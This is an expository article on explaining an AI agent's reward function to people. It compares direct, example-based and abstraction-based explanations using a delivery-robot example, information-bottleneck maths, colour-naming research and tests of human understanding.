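# Explaining an AI agent's objectives through abstractions: effects on understanding, workload and trust compared with direct and example-based explanations

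## What does it mean to explain an agent's objective, and in what ways can it be done?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. The program, or the robot it controls, is called the *agent*. It receives a numerical score after each action, and over many attempts it settles on behaviour that earns a high total. The rule that assigns the scores, called the *reward function*, is therefore the agent's objective for practical purposes.

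Explaining the objective means conveying that rule to a person. A direct explanation shows the rule itself. An example-based explanation shows samples of the agent's behaviour and leaves the person to work out the rule. An abstraction-based explanation shows a simplified rule, in which a few broad ideas stand in for many details. The choice matters because people have limited attention. A complete explanation may take more mental effort than they can spare, and a simpler one may leave out something they needed to know. The choice may also affect how much they trust the agent.

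### A delivery robot and its reward

*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) uses the example of a robot that carries packages over difficult ground. The robot's objective assigns values in the proportion −1 for each step, −3 for driving through mud and 3.5 for recharging its battery. A robot in a real town would need a longer list, so the version used here adds gravel, pedestrians and cyclists, with invented values, to make the example rich enough to explain in several ways.

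| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Takes a step | −1 |
| Drives through mud | −3 |
| Drives over gravel | −1.5 |
| Passes within a metre of a pedestrian | −6 |
| Passes within a metre of a cyclist | −5 |
| Recharges its battery | +3.5 |

The left column lists the *features*, the measurable aspects of a situation on which the reward depends. The right column lists the *weights*, which fix how much each feature counts and in which direction. In the notation common to this field, which Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, also use with slightly different letters, the reward is

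R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w₆φ₆(s).

Here s is the *state*, the robot's situation (its position, the ground under its wheels and who is nearby). The symbol φ (phi) is the list of feature values in that state, and w is the list of weights. The dot means multiplying each feature value by its weight and adding the results. A step through mud right beside a pedestrian therefore scores −1 − 3 − 6 = −10.

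The robot maximises the total over a whole *trajectory*, the sequence of situations and actions that makes up a route, so it will take a bad step now to get better ones later. Its *policy* is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. Suppose a patch of mud lies on the direct route and going round it takes two extra steps. The mud lowers the total by 3 and the detour lowers it by 2, so the best policy is to go round. If the detour took four extra steps, the same robot would drive straight through. The table has no entry for detours because they follow from the weights and the layout of the streets. A person who knows the objective can therefore predict behaviour in streets the robot has never visited.

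Inference from the robot's behaviour to the weights is much weaker. Doubling every weight in the table would not change the robot's behaviour, so an observer can at best infer the weights relative to one another, and usually far less than that from a single route.

Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) point out in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* that a weighted sum of features can in principle represent any objective, because a feature can be as complicated as one likes. But any explanation in terms of weights presupposes that the person understands the features. Lee and colleagues give "aggressiveness" in driving as a feature that is hard to define, and a person who learns that it has a weight of −4 has not learned much.

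### Why a person might need to know the objective

One reason to explain an agent's objective is to help people predict what it will do. Huang and colleagues describe a passenger in a self-driving car that must change lanes quickly before a right turn. The car brakes hard and merges behind another vehicle. A passenger who knows that the car puts safety far above efficiency would have expected this, while one who doesn't may be frightened. The passenger needs only a qualitative understanding of the car's tradeoffs, not the equation that defines its objective.

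Supervision requires more. Lee and colleagues describe an engineer who must certify a delivery robot and wants to know whether it balances efficiency and safety on all the terrain it might encounter. Suppose someone had typed −0.5 for the cyclist weight instead of −5. The robot would then brush past a cyclist to save a single step, but it would drive without fault on a test day without cyclists. The engineer could spot the error at once in the table of weights, but not by watching those test drives alone.

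The third reason is correction, which is needed because people are bad at writing reward functions. Sanneman (2023) observes in the doctoral thesis *Transparent Value Alignment* that both experts and non-experts often cannot list their objectives completely, accurately and in a form that a planning program can use. Engineers therefore often have the robot estimate the objective from a person's demonstrations, corrections, or choices between two behaviours. Inferring a reward function from behaviour in this way is called *inverse reinforcement learning*, and the larger aim of matching the agent's objective to the person's is called *value alignment*. The estimate may be wrong, and the teacher may not notice. Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, point to the gap between what a robot has learned and what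 its teacher thinks it has learned.

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which a simulated person wants one of four meals and a simulated robot must help cook it without being told which. When the person acted as if the robot already knew the recipe, the pair made the right meal 46% of the time. When the person chose actions based on what the robot currently believed, and the robot interpreted them accordingly, they succeeded 97% of the time. This second approach assumes that the person can work out what the robot believes. Real people cannot observe that directly, but an explanation of the robot's current objective is one way to inform them.

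Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah of MIT argued in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) that a person who can see where a robot's understanding of the reward falls short will teach it faster and better. They later named this process in *Transparent Value Alignment* (2023). The person teaches, and the robot infers a reward function from the teaching and explains it. The person compares the explanation with what they want, finds the discrepancy, and aims the next lesson at it, which starts the loop again. Each gives the other information and draws inferences from what they receive, since the robot is estimating the person's objective while the person is estimating what the robot has inferred.

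*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) shows one round of the loop on a real robot arm, which people guided as it carried a mug over a table. The mug should stay upright, close to the table, and away from a laptop and people. If the distance to the laptop varies a good deal between demonstrations, the teacher may not care about the laptop, or may have been busy keeping the mug level, and the demonstrations alone don't show which. The method identifies such a feature by its variability, and the robot says it is uncertain how to handle it before requesting more demonstrations.

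Twelve people tried three versions: a bare request for demonstrations, a request after watching the robot carry out what it had learned, and a request that named the uncertain feature. Only the last improved the learned reward on average, by 0.021 on a scale where 1 is the full range of reward across the test trajectories. The other two reduced it by 0.018 and 0.016. These effects are small, and the conditions were favourable because the experimenters made sure that the robot always named the right feature. The learning algorithm also gave the named feature extra weight in that version alone, so the gain reflects both the explanation and the algorithm. Watching the robot make mistakes helped the teachers no more than the bare request did, which is some evidence that a person who sees a fault in behaviour may not see which part of the objective caused it.

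### Explaining an objective and explaining an action

Most work on explaining reinforcement-learning agents explains something other than their objectives. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain the policy as a whole, a particular sequence of events, or a particular action, and has no separate category for objectives.

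An explanation of an agent's objective should apply to situations nobody has asked about yet, whereas an explanation of an action only accounts for one choice in one situation. For example, "The robot turned left because there was mud ahead" is a good explanation of an action, but it fits both a robot with a penalty of 3 for crossing mud and one with a penalty of 300. These robots would behave very differently when avoiding mud required a long detour.

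Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested whether people can identify an agent's goal from explanations of its decisions. They trained agents to play the video game *Ms. Pac-Man* with four different reward functions: eat dots, eat energy pills and ghosts, survive, or lose a life as fast as possible. One hundred participants saw the explanations for an agent and had to pick its goal from the four. They scored 28.7% with a sentence describing the agent's next action and 22.5% with an image highlighting the parts of the screen that most influenced that action, both close to the 25% expected from guessing.

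Participants did better with explanations of what the agent expected to happen later. Their accuracy was 53.0% with a video of a similar moment from the agent's training and 34.9% with a summary of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 time steps. The second figure somewhat overstates how well the method worked, because participants did well on the agent that was trying to lose a life, the only one with negative rewards, but stayed near chance on the other three. A forecast of rewards is evidently of limited use to people who don't know what the rewards are for.

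### Six ways to explain the delivery robot

In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sanneman and Shah divided explanations of linear reward functions into six kinds, three that describe the features and three that describe behaviour. They later tested a broad range of techniques on people in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), but each kind has a strength and a weakness that one can predict without testing.

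One way to explain the robot's objective is to show the person the whole reward function, as the table of six features and weights. With a map, the person could in principle use the table to answer any question about the robot's behaviour. But to predict a route, they must think of the plausible routes, count the mud, gravel, people and steps along each, multiply the counts by the weights, add the results and compare the totals. Lee and colleagues doubt that people can do this precisely when there are many features, and Sanneman and colleagues warn that a person who receives too much information may take in only part of it, or none.

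An explanation can show only **a subset of the features**, such as those with the largest weights: pedestrians −6, cyclists −5 and recharging +3.5. This leaves less to read and the numbers are still exact, but the person isn't told that the robot avoids mud. A more serious omission is the penalty for each step, which is left out because it is the smallest number in the table. Over a delivery of forty steps it adds up to 40 points, more than the penalty for six close encounters with pedestrians. Someone who saw only the three large weights would have no reason to expect the robot to prefer short routes. A small weight on something that happens constantly can matter more than a large weight on something rare, so choosing the subset well requires knowledge of the robot's surroundings.

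**An abstraction** merges features instead of dropping them. Pedestrians and cyclists become "people", at about −5.5, and mud and gravel become "rough ground", at about −2.25, while steps and recharging stay as they are. The explanation now has four lines instead of six and still covers every concern, but it is less precise within the groups. A person given this explanation would expect the robot to take a two-step detour round gravel, since the penalty for rough ground is 2.25 and the penalty for the detour is 2. In fact the robot drives over the gravel, because the penalty for gravel alone is only 1.5. Whether such an error matters depends on how often the robot meets gravel and on who drew the groups, which may be a designer or an algorithm. An abstraction can also group situations instead of features, for instance by colouring a street map in three shades according to the size of the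 robot's penalty in each area.

**Trajectories.** The person sees the robot drive a route but doesn't see the weights. If the robot takes two extra steps to avoid a muddy square, the penalty for mud must be at least as large as the penalty for two steps. If on another day it drives through mud to avoid a four-step detour, the penalty for mud can be no larger than that for four steps. This takes no more arithmetic than people do informally when they watch one another, and they see the same kind of behavior they will later have to predict. But a route is informative only about the choices it contains, so the muddy route reveals nothing about how the robot treats cyclists. In Huang and colleagues' example, a car on an empty highway keeps to its lane at the speed limit however it balances safety against efficiency, so a passenger could watch it for hours and learn nothing about that balance.

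A **policy summary** is a set of short scenes chosen from varied situations. In one the robot makes a three-step detour to a charger, in another it passes up a charger four steps away, and in a third it goes five steps out of its way to avoid a pedestrian. The summary covers much more of the objective than one route does, and watching it takes less time than following the robot around town. Its usefulness depends on which scenes are chosen. Lee and colleagues describe two approaches to choosing them. One uses rules of thumb, such as showing the states where the choice of action makes the most difference. The other models how a learner draws inferences and picks the examples that would narrow those inferences fastest. A selection of dramatic moments can misrepresent the robot's ordinary behavior, and a method built on a wrong model of the viewer will choose the wrong scenes. With either approach,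 the person still has to infer the objective's weights from the scenes.

An explanation can **split action values by reward component**. An *action value*, usually written Q(s, a), is the total reward the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Because the reward is a sum, this total can be split into the part due to each feature. Suppose the robot is at a junction where going straight on means six steps and one patch of mud, for −6 and −3, a total of −9. Turning left means eight clean steps, for −8. The robot turns left, and a person who sees both breakdowns can see that it took two extra steps to avoid one patch of mud. Of the explanations on the list, this kind connects a concrete choice most directly to the features behind it.

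It does so for only one junction at a time, though, and the numbers are not weights. A component of −8 might come from eight steps at 1 point each or four at 2, and the person cannot tell which without also knowing the route. If the agent learned from experience, the values are also estimates and may be inaccurate. Saulières classifies this technique as an explanation of single actions, while Sanneman and Shah classify it as an explanation of reward. Both classifications are reasonable, because one breakdown explains one left turn, but a person could begin to reconstruct the table only by comparing breakdowns from many junctions.

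## How is an abstraction of a reward function made, and what does it lose?

Merging mud with gravel and pedestrians with cyclists cut the delivery robot's table from six lines to four. Making an abstraction like this takes two decisions, which things to group and what value to give each group. Here each group got the average of its members' weights, so "rough ground" got −2.25, the average of −3 and −1.5, but an average is not always the best value. In the older method, people choose the groups and a computer fits the values. In the newer method, an algorithm does both, and the designer sets only how much detail to keep.

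### Concepts that people choose

Sanneman and Shah describe the hand-made method in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*. A designer picks a few higher-level concepts and defines each one from the original features. The method then calculates the true reward and the concept values in a large sample of situations, and uses linear regression to find the concept weights that minimize the total squared difference between true and predicted reward. The person sees the concepts and their fitted weights, but not the original weights.

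Suppose the true reward is R = 4a + b, where the features a and b vary independently and each has a variance of 1. The designer merges them into the single concept c = a + b. The best weight for c is the covariance of R and c divided by the variance of c. The covariance is 4 + 1 = 5 and the variance is 2, so the weight is 2.5 and the explanation reads "reward = 2.5(a + b)". What it gets wrong is the remainder,

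R − 2.5(a + b) = 1.5a − 1.5b,

which has a variance of 4.5. The true reward has a variance of 16 + 1 = 17, so about 26% of the variance disappears and about 74% survives.

How much the merger loses depends on how similar the two original weights are. If they were 4 and 4, the concept would reproduce the reward exactly. If they were 4 and −4, the covariance would be zero, and so would the best weight. The explanation would then predict the same reward everywhere, even though the agent cares strongly about both features.

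When features vary independently and equally, the best weight for a concept is the average of its features' original weights, and the loss grows with the spread of those weights. Suppose the numbers of muddy patches, gravel patches, pedestrians and cyclists along the delivery robot's routes vary in this way. Then "people" keeps 99% of the variance due to pedestrians and cyclists, and "rough ground" keeps 90% of the variance due to mud and gravel. A concept that merged cyclists (−5) with recharging (+3.5) would have a weight of −0.75 and keep 3% of the variance due to them.

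Real features seldom vary equally and independently. If mud varied three times as much as gravel, regression would give it three times the influence, and the weight for rough ground would be about −2.6 instead of −2.25. Correlation also affects how much the abstraction loses. In the example with weights 4 and 1, the merged concept keeps 96% of the variance when a and b have a correlation of 0.8, because they mostly rise and fall together, but only 48% when the correlation is −0.5. The same abstraction of the same objective can therefore be good in one town and poor in another. Sanneman drew a compatible conclusion from experiments with people, that a designer has to suit the abstraction to the domain, the context and the user.

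A high percentage of preserved variance also doesn't guarantee good predictions of behaviour. Suppose the agent with R = 4a + b can have either one more unit of a or two more units of b. It takes the a, because that is worth 4 and the b is worth 2. A person who knows only "2.5(a + b)" would expect it to take the b, because that formula values the b at 5 and the a at 2.5. The explanation preserves about three quarters of the variance, but it weights a and b equally, so it can lead to wrong predictions when the agent must choose between them.

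### Where the concepts come from

Sanneman and Shah credit two earlier papers with the idea of explaining a model in a user's own concepts. One is *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback* (Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2020), which uses medical records. These records list hundreds of narrow codes for drugs and diagnoses, while a doctor thinks in broader terms such as "this patient has anxiety". The user starts each concept with one obvious code, such as "generalized anxiety". The program then proposes more codes one at a time for the user to accept or reject. It favours codes that would improve the model's predictions and that resemble those already accepted. A concept counts as present if any of its codes appears in the record. After each acceptance, the program refits a simple weighted model on the concepts.

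The user's veto makes the concepts intelligible, but it can reduce accuracy. Adding "other insomnia" to the concept "anxiety" might well improve the prediction of a patient's psychiatric outcome, but a clinician would refuse it because insomnia is not anxiety. Lage and Doshi-Velez tested the procedure with simulated users and found that it recovers a known set of concepts from few answers. The test did not measure how much practising clinicians would like working with it.

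The other paper, *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020), concerns sequences of actions, which makes it closer to reinforcement learning. The user names concepts, such as "skull on the left" in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, and the program trains a classifier to recognise each one from examples. The user can then ask why the agent did not follow another plan. In one case, the agent plans to jump over a skull, at a total cost of 20, and the user suggests attacking it instead. The program's explanation is that attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500.

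An "at least" statement gives the *lowest* cost the program finds for the action in any situation where the named concepts hold, whereas regression reports something like a typical cost. For the delivery robot, the statement would be that rough ground costs at least 1.5, which is true of both mud and gravel. A person told this would not make the mistake from the previous section, where the average of 2.25 suggested that the robot would take two extra steps to avoid gravel, but they would not learn that mud costs twice as much as gravel. The method of Sreedharan and colleagues also reports that the user's list of concepts is incomplete if no combination of them accounts for the agent's preference. Regression always returns some weights, even when a concept merges 4 with −4 and gets a weight of zero.

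### Groups that an algorithm chooses

The automatic method comes from information theory. Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced the *information bottleneck* in 1999 as a general way to compress data while keeping what is relevant to some question. Sanneman and colleagues applied it to reward functions. Let X be the situation, such as a cell on a map, and Y the reward there. Let Z be the group that stands for the situation in the explanation, such as one shade on a heat map. The person sees only Z, so everything they learn about the reward has to pass through it, which is the bottleneck. The method looks for the grouping that maximises

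I(Y;Z) − βI(X;Z).

The symbol I stands for *mutual information*, the number of bits that one quantity gives about another. The first term measures how much the group tells us about the reward, and the second measures how much it tells us about the exact situation. The designer sets β, the penalty on detail. Raising β yields fewer, larger groups.

The second term is the *complexity* of the abstraction. Written out, it is

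I(X;Z) = Σ p(x) p(z|x) log₂ [p(z|x) / p(z)],

where the sum runs over all situations and groups, p(x) is the probability of situation x, p(z|x) is the probability that x belongs to group z, and p(z) is the overall probability of the group. When each situation belongs to exactly one group and the groups are equally likely, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of groups.

Sanneman and colleagues measure what the abstraction loses by its *distortion*,

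D = (1/n) Σ (Ŷ(z(x)) − y(x))².

Here n is the number of situations, y(x) is the true reward in situation x, and Ŷ(z(x)) is the best prediction of that reward from the group alone, which is the group's average reward. Distortion is thus the average squared error when someone predicts rewards knowing only the explanation, and knowing it perfectly.

For example, a strip might have eight equally likely cells with rewards 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, −0.4, −0.6, −0.8 and −1. If all eight form one group, the best prediction is their average, 0, and the distortion (the average squared error) is 0.54. If the first four form one group and the last four another, the predictions are 0.7 and −0.7, which are within 0.3 of every cell's reward in their groups, and the distortion falls to 0.05.

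| Grouping | Complexity (bits) | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| One group | 0 | 0.54 |
| Two groups of neighbours | 1 | 0.05 |
| Two groups of alternate cells | 1 | 0.53 |
| Four groups of neighbours | 2 | 0.01 |
| Eight separate cells | 3 | 0 |

The last row is a direct explanation, since it gives the reward of every cell. Direct and abstract explanations therefore lie on one scale, with direct explanations at the end where distortion is zero. The first bit of detail removes 0.49 of the distortion, the second 0.04 and the third 0.01. A designer who goes from eight groups to two thus loses very little accuracy and has much less detail to present.

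How the cells are grouped matters as much as how many groups there are. Putting the first, third, fifth and seventh cells in one group and the rest in the other also takes 1 bit, but the group averages are 0.1 and −0.1, and the distortion is 0.53, hardly better than with no explanation. A person shown this grouping would have as much to remember as with the good one but would learn almost nothing.

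In the bottleneck formula, mutual information treats rewards as labels, so 0.8 counts as no nearer to 1 than −1 does. Every cell in the strip has its own reward, so the reward identifies the cell, and I(Y;Z) equals I(X;Z) for any grouping. Both two-group versions therefore score 1 bit on each term, even though one is good and the other is bad. One remedy is to blur the rewards, so that each cell stands for a spread of values around its own and neighbouring cells overlap. The other is to put squared error directly into the objective, as in *rate distortion theory*, the branch of information theory concerned with how few bits suffice for a given error. If a designer minimises distortion plus λ times complexity, the two groups of neighbours give a lower total than every other row of the table for any λ between 0.04 and 0.49. Sanneman and colleagues prefer to measure distortion because rewards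 are continuous numbers.

They built their abstractions for two small worlds. One was a grid of 25 cells in which the best cell has a reward of 1 and the reward falls by 0.33 with each step away from it. To separate the effect of complexity from that of distortion, they also made deliberately unsuitable groupings, for instance by having the algorithm predict a cell's column instead of its reward, which divides the grid into vertical strips. For this grid, five vertical strips work out to 2.3 bits and a distortion of 0.11, about half that of a single group. Two groups, one of cells within two steps of the best cell and one of all the others, are both simpler and more accurate, at 1 bit and a distortion of 0.07.

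In the same grid, an abstraction can reach zero distortion with fewer bits than a direct explanation. A direct explanation names the 25 cells separately, which takes 4.6 bits. The cells have only seven different rewards, one for each possible distance, so grouping them by reward reproduces the whole function with about 2.5 bits.

The second world consisted of 122 colours whose reward depended on how much blue they contained. When the algorithm grouped them by the amount of red instead, the two groups had average rewards of 0.43 and 0.47, so knowing a colour's group was almost no help in predicting its reward. In another version of this world, the reward rose and fell as the amount of blue increased, from 0.5 for the colours with the least blue to −0.5 for the next band, then to 0, 0.75, 1 and −1. An accurate grouping had to put colours with very little blue together with others that had a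 moderate amount, and leave out those in between. A person would struggle to name such a group, although a solver can handle it easily. The complexity measure does not reflect this difficulty because it depends only on the sizes of the groups, not on whether their members have anything obvious in common.

### What an average error can hide

Suppose that all the situations labelled "open road" in an explanation have a reward of −1, except for one in 2,000, in which a cyclist is about to swerve into the robot's path and the reward is −11. Treating them as a single group gives a distortion of 0.05, the same as for the two groups of neighbours in the strip, where no prediction was off by more than 0.3. But the prediction for the cyclist situation, which a safety engineer most needs to know about, is off by 10.

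Giving the dangerous situation its own group would add only 0.006 bits, because a label that almost never applies carries very little information on average. So an algorithm that weighs squared error against bits would probably make the exception explicit. But a person has to read and remember the extra line however rarely it applies. A designer explaining the reward function to people would naturally limit the number of lines, and may then find that another split reduces the average error more and leave the exception hidden in a larger group. The original bottleneck formula handles the exception even worse, because it treats rewards as labels and so gives the exception no more importance at −11 than at −1.1.

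One alternative is to judge a grouping by its worst error. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, do this for agents that decide using a short list of human-understandable concepts. People or a language model supply a large bank of candidate concepts, and an algorithm selects a few. This lies between the hand-made method and the bottleneck, since people can state what each group means but don't have to choose the final set by hand. The error ε of a grouping is the largest difference between the agent's values for the same action in any two situations in the same group. If an agent acts on the concepts alone, its expected total reward falls short of the best possible by at most 2ε/(1 − γ)², where γ, the discount factor, sets how much future rewards count.

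This guarantee is weak because, with a typical γ of 0.9, it allows a shortfall of up to 200 times ε. Raman and colleagues say a tighter bound is hard to obtain. Finding the best set of concepts is also NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

The paper's smallest example shows that distortion can also mislead in the other direction. Four states form a loop. States 1 and 3 give a reward of 1, and states 2 and 4 give nothing. The concept "even-numbered" separates the good states from the bad ones perfectly. The concept "divisible by three" picks out state 3 but groups state 1 with the two bad ones, which leaves two thirds of the distortion in place. Yet an agent that knows only the second concept earns 9.1 on average, compared with 9.5 for the first. It can reach state 3 in a step or two and stay there, so it hardly needs to know about state 1. Whether an error in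 the reward leads to an error about behaviour depends on the choices the agent faces, which neither complexity nor distortion measures.

### Colour words as a model of good grouping

Ordinary language appears to group things in a similar way, which is one reason to think people might be able to use such groups, though nothing in the mathematics so far implies that they can. English speakers use "red" most of the time and "crimson" when the shade matters. Having more colour words lets speakers be more precise but also gives them more to learn.

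The best evidence is in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018). It uses the World Color Survey, in which native speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies named 330 colour chips, and similar data from English. In its model, a speaker has a colour in mind and says a word for it, and a listener tries to work out the colour from the word. Complexity is the number of bits the word carries about the speaker's idea of the colour, and accuracy is the number of bits it gives the listener about the actual colour. The model treats the speaker's idea of a colour as a spread of similar shades instead of a point, which is the first of the two remedies above. This is why merging two similar blues loses less information than merging a blue with an orange.

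For each level of complexity, one can calculate the greatest accuracy any set of words could achieve. *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018), a shorter account of the same project, describes the two ends of the resulting curve as a single word for everything and a separate word for every colour. All 111 languages lie close to the curve. Much like the two groups of neighbours in the strip of eight cells, they also lie near its steepest part, where each extra bit of complexity adds the most accuracy.

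Where a language puts the boundaries between its colour words matters, as boundaries do for rewards. The researchers tested this by shifting all of each language's colour words by the same amount around the colour circle, as if "red" had slid towards orange and "blue" towards purple. They made 39 variants of each language, which kept the number of categories and their rough shapes but moved the boundaries. In 93% of cases, the real language achieved a better trade-off than every one of its variants. The researchers also tested a rival theory that measures complexity by the number of common colour words instead of by bits. Under that theory, languages fell much further from the optimum, by 0.70 on average against 0.18, which gives some support to bits as a measure of what people find demanding.

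*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a review, reports that later work found the same pattern in names for containers and animals, systems of personal pronouns, and grammatical markers of number and tense, all of which lie near the bottleneck optimum. The colour terms that researchers elicited from language models also lie near it.

In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of neural networks to play a game in which one had to tell the other which colour it meant. The networks invented vocabularies about as efficient as those of human languages, provided they had to communicate in discrete symbols. The efficiency of colour words may therefore be a general property of communication in discrete symbols and reveal little about human minds in particular. Ease of learning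 may also explain why word meanings resemble one another across languages. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026) survey it alongside efficient communication, the other main explanation, in *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*.

Colour words are also only a loose analogy for explanations. Speakers of a language have used its colour words since childhood, whereas someone who receives an explanation meets its groups for the first time. An abstraction of a reward function also groups situations that receive similar rewards, and these may look nothing alike, unlike the shades that share a colour word. Experiments are needed to show whether people benefit from such groups. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* reports experiments with hand-made abstractions, and Sanneman and colleagues tested automatic ones.

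### What the automatic method needs

The solver that Sanneman and colleagues used needs the full joint distribution of situations and rewards, meaning every situation, how likely it is, and its reward. This is easy to provide for a 25-cell grid with a hand-written reward. For a delivery robot, someone would have to estimate how often it meets a cyclist on gravel, and a wrong estimate would distort the grouping even if the reward function were correct. Some error is tolerable, at least when the groups come from a list of concepts. Raman and colleagues prove that if every action value is off by at most δ, the worst error of the chosen grouping rises by no more than 4δ.

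The other difficulty is size. There are more than four quintillion ways to divide 25 cells into groups, and although a solver doesn't have to try them all, its work grows quickly with the number of situations. Sanneman and colleagues warn that their exact method may not scale to larger domains. *Pareto-Optimal Clustering with the Primal Deterministic Information Bottleneck* (2022) applies a version of the method with strict group boundaries to colours in photographs. Although a standard digital colour consists of just three numbers with 256 levels each, there are more than 16 million possible colours. That is too many to cluster, so the paper simplifies the data before running the algorithm.

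One way to avoid this problem is to approximate. In *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity* (2025), neural networks learn to compress by playing a colour-naming game with each other. Colour is a small enough domain to compute the exact optimum, so the results can be checked against it.

Another approach is to allow only groups of a convenient shape. Larsson, Maity and Tsiotras (2025), in *A Dual Approach for Hierarchical Information-Theoretic Tree Abstractions*, divide a map into four squares, divide any of those into four again, and continue wherever the extra detail justifies the added bits. Each split adds a known amount of complexity and a known amount of relevant information, which makes finding the best map tractable. The designer can also fix how much relevant information the map must retain and obtain the simplest map that retains it,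 without searching for the right value of β. They aim to save memory and computation on board a robot. For a human reader, square blocks would be easy to see and describe, but two patches of mud at opposite ends of town would remain separate blocks even if their rewards were identical.

Larsson and colleagues also assume that the distribution is known. A program can look up the reward of any situation when an engineer wrote the reward function, or when a robot estimated weights for features that people had named. A reward function that exists only as a trained neural network is harder to abstract. A program can still compute its value for any input, but it may have no named features to group.

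## How are understanding, workload and trust measured?

A designer can calculate an abstraction's complexity and distortion without user tests, but testing whether it helps people requires participants. The results depend on the choice of test. For example, someone can list an agent's priorities correctly but fail to predict its route, or say they trust a robot but watch it constantly.

### Four tests of understanding

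When Sanneman and Shah planned their experiments in 2021, they found no comprehensive way to assess whether a person understands a reward function. Earlier researchers had asked people to predict an agent's next action, identify its best route, or say whether an explanation was helpful. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* proposes four tests to be used together.

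| Test | What the person does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Free response | Describes what the agent considers and how much each factor matters | Overlap with the true features and their order |
| Feature sub-selection | Picks the relevant features from a list that includes false ones, and weights them | The same overlap |
| Preference elicitation | Picks the best of several trajectories | Share of correct choices |
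| Best demonstration | Produces the trajectory they think is best for the agent | Reward earned, relative to the best possible |

The overlap is the number of items that appear in both the person's answer and the truth, divided by the number that appear in either. Items include features and comparisons of two features' weights. Suppose a robot's objective has only two features, mud and steps, and mud has more weight. The truth then has three items: mud, steps, and "mud counts more than steps". A person who answers "mud, then gravel, then steps" gives three features and three comparisons. Three of these six items are true, so including gravel halves the score from 1 to 0.5.

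For the best demonstration, the 2021 formula is

BD = 1 − [R(ξ*) − R(ξᴴ)] / R(ξ*).

Here ξ (xi) is a trajectory, ξ* is the best one, ξᴴ is the person's, and R is the total reward under the agent's true reward function. If the best trajectory earns 10 and the person's earns 7, the score is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7.

This formula goes wrong when every option has a negative total, as at the delivery robot's junction, where turning left earned −8 and going straight on earned −9. A person who chose to go straight on would score 1 − 1/(−8) = 1.125, which is better than perfect. The version that Sanneman and colleagues used in 2023 avoids the problem by bringing in the worst possible trajectory, ξ⁻:

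BD = 1 − [R(ξ*) − R(ξᴴ)] / [R(ξ*) − R(ξ⁻)].

If the best trajectory earns 10, the worst −10 and the person's 7, the score is now 1 − 3/20 = 0.85, which is higher than under the old formula. On a map where the worst trajectory earns −90, the same answer would score 0.97. Best-demonstration scores from different maps are therefore hard to compare.

Participants who guess can still score above zero, since a route halfway between the worst and the best scores 0.5. In the 2023 experiments, people chose a shortest path between opposite corners of a five-by-five grid, which has only 70 possible routes. Some found the best one by luck after an explanation that contained no useful information.

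For knowledge of the features, Sanneman and colleagues used a simpler test called *feature ranking*. The person ranks a given set of features by importance, and the score is

FR = |W_H ∩ W_GT| / |W_H ∪ W_GT|,

where W_H is the set of pairwise statements implied by the person's ranking and W_GT is the set implied by the true one ("GT" is for ground truth). If the true order is A, B, C, the true statements are A > B, A > C and B > C. A person who answers A, C, B implies A > C, A > B and C > B. The two sets share two statements and contain four distinct ones between them, so the score is 2/4 = 0.5. That is not much of an achievement, since someone who picked one of the six possible orders at random would score 0.4 on average.

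A person given an abstraction cannot order the features it merges, which lowers their score on this measure. Suppose someone perfectly remembers the four-line version of the delivery robot's objective, which merges pedestrians with cyclists and mud with gravel. Of the 15 true statements comparing two of the six original features, they get 13 right and call the other two pairs ties. If each tie counts as a statement, the score is 13/17, or 0.76. Some of the loss in measured understanding therefore comes from what the abstraction leaves out, however well the person has learned it.

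The ranking also ignores the sign of a weight and uses only its size. In the sample answer that Sanneman and colleagues showed participants, squares worth +1 and squares worth −1 share the top rank. A person who believed that the delivery robot is rewarded for driving close to pedestrians could therefore get full marks.

### Knowing the weights and knowing the behaviour

Researchers have used many tests of understanding without first checking what the tests measure. Sanneman and Shah (2023), in *Validating metrics for reward alignment in human-autonomy teaming*, checked this for four measures of how closely a person's reward function matches an agent's. They gave the tests to people and ran a *factor analysis*, a statistical method that looks for groups of scores that rise and fall together across people and treats each group as the sign of a common underlying factor.

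Sanneman summarises the result as two factors. *Feature alignment* is how similar the person's features and weights are to the agent's, and *policy alignment* is how similar the resulting behaviour is. When the agent's reward function is fixed and the person is learning about it from an explanation, these become feature understanding and policy understanding. The policy tests had weaker *loadings*, meaning their scores were less closely related to the factor they were supposed to reflect. Sanneman and colleagues think this is probably because turning a reward function into a good plan is an additional difficulty.

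The result is a good reason to report two scores instead of the single total that the 2021 proposal also included. It is weaker evidence that the two factors are separate kinds of knowledge, because tests with similar questions and formats tend to produce similar scores anyway. It also does not show whether either factor predicts how well someone would supervise a real robot.

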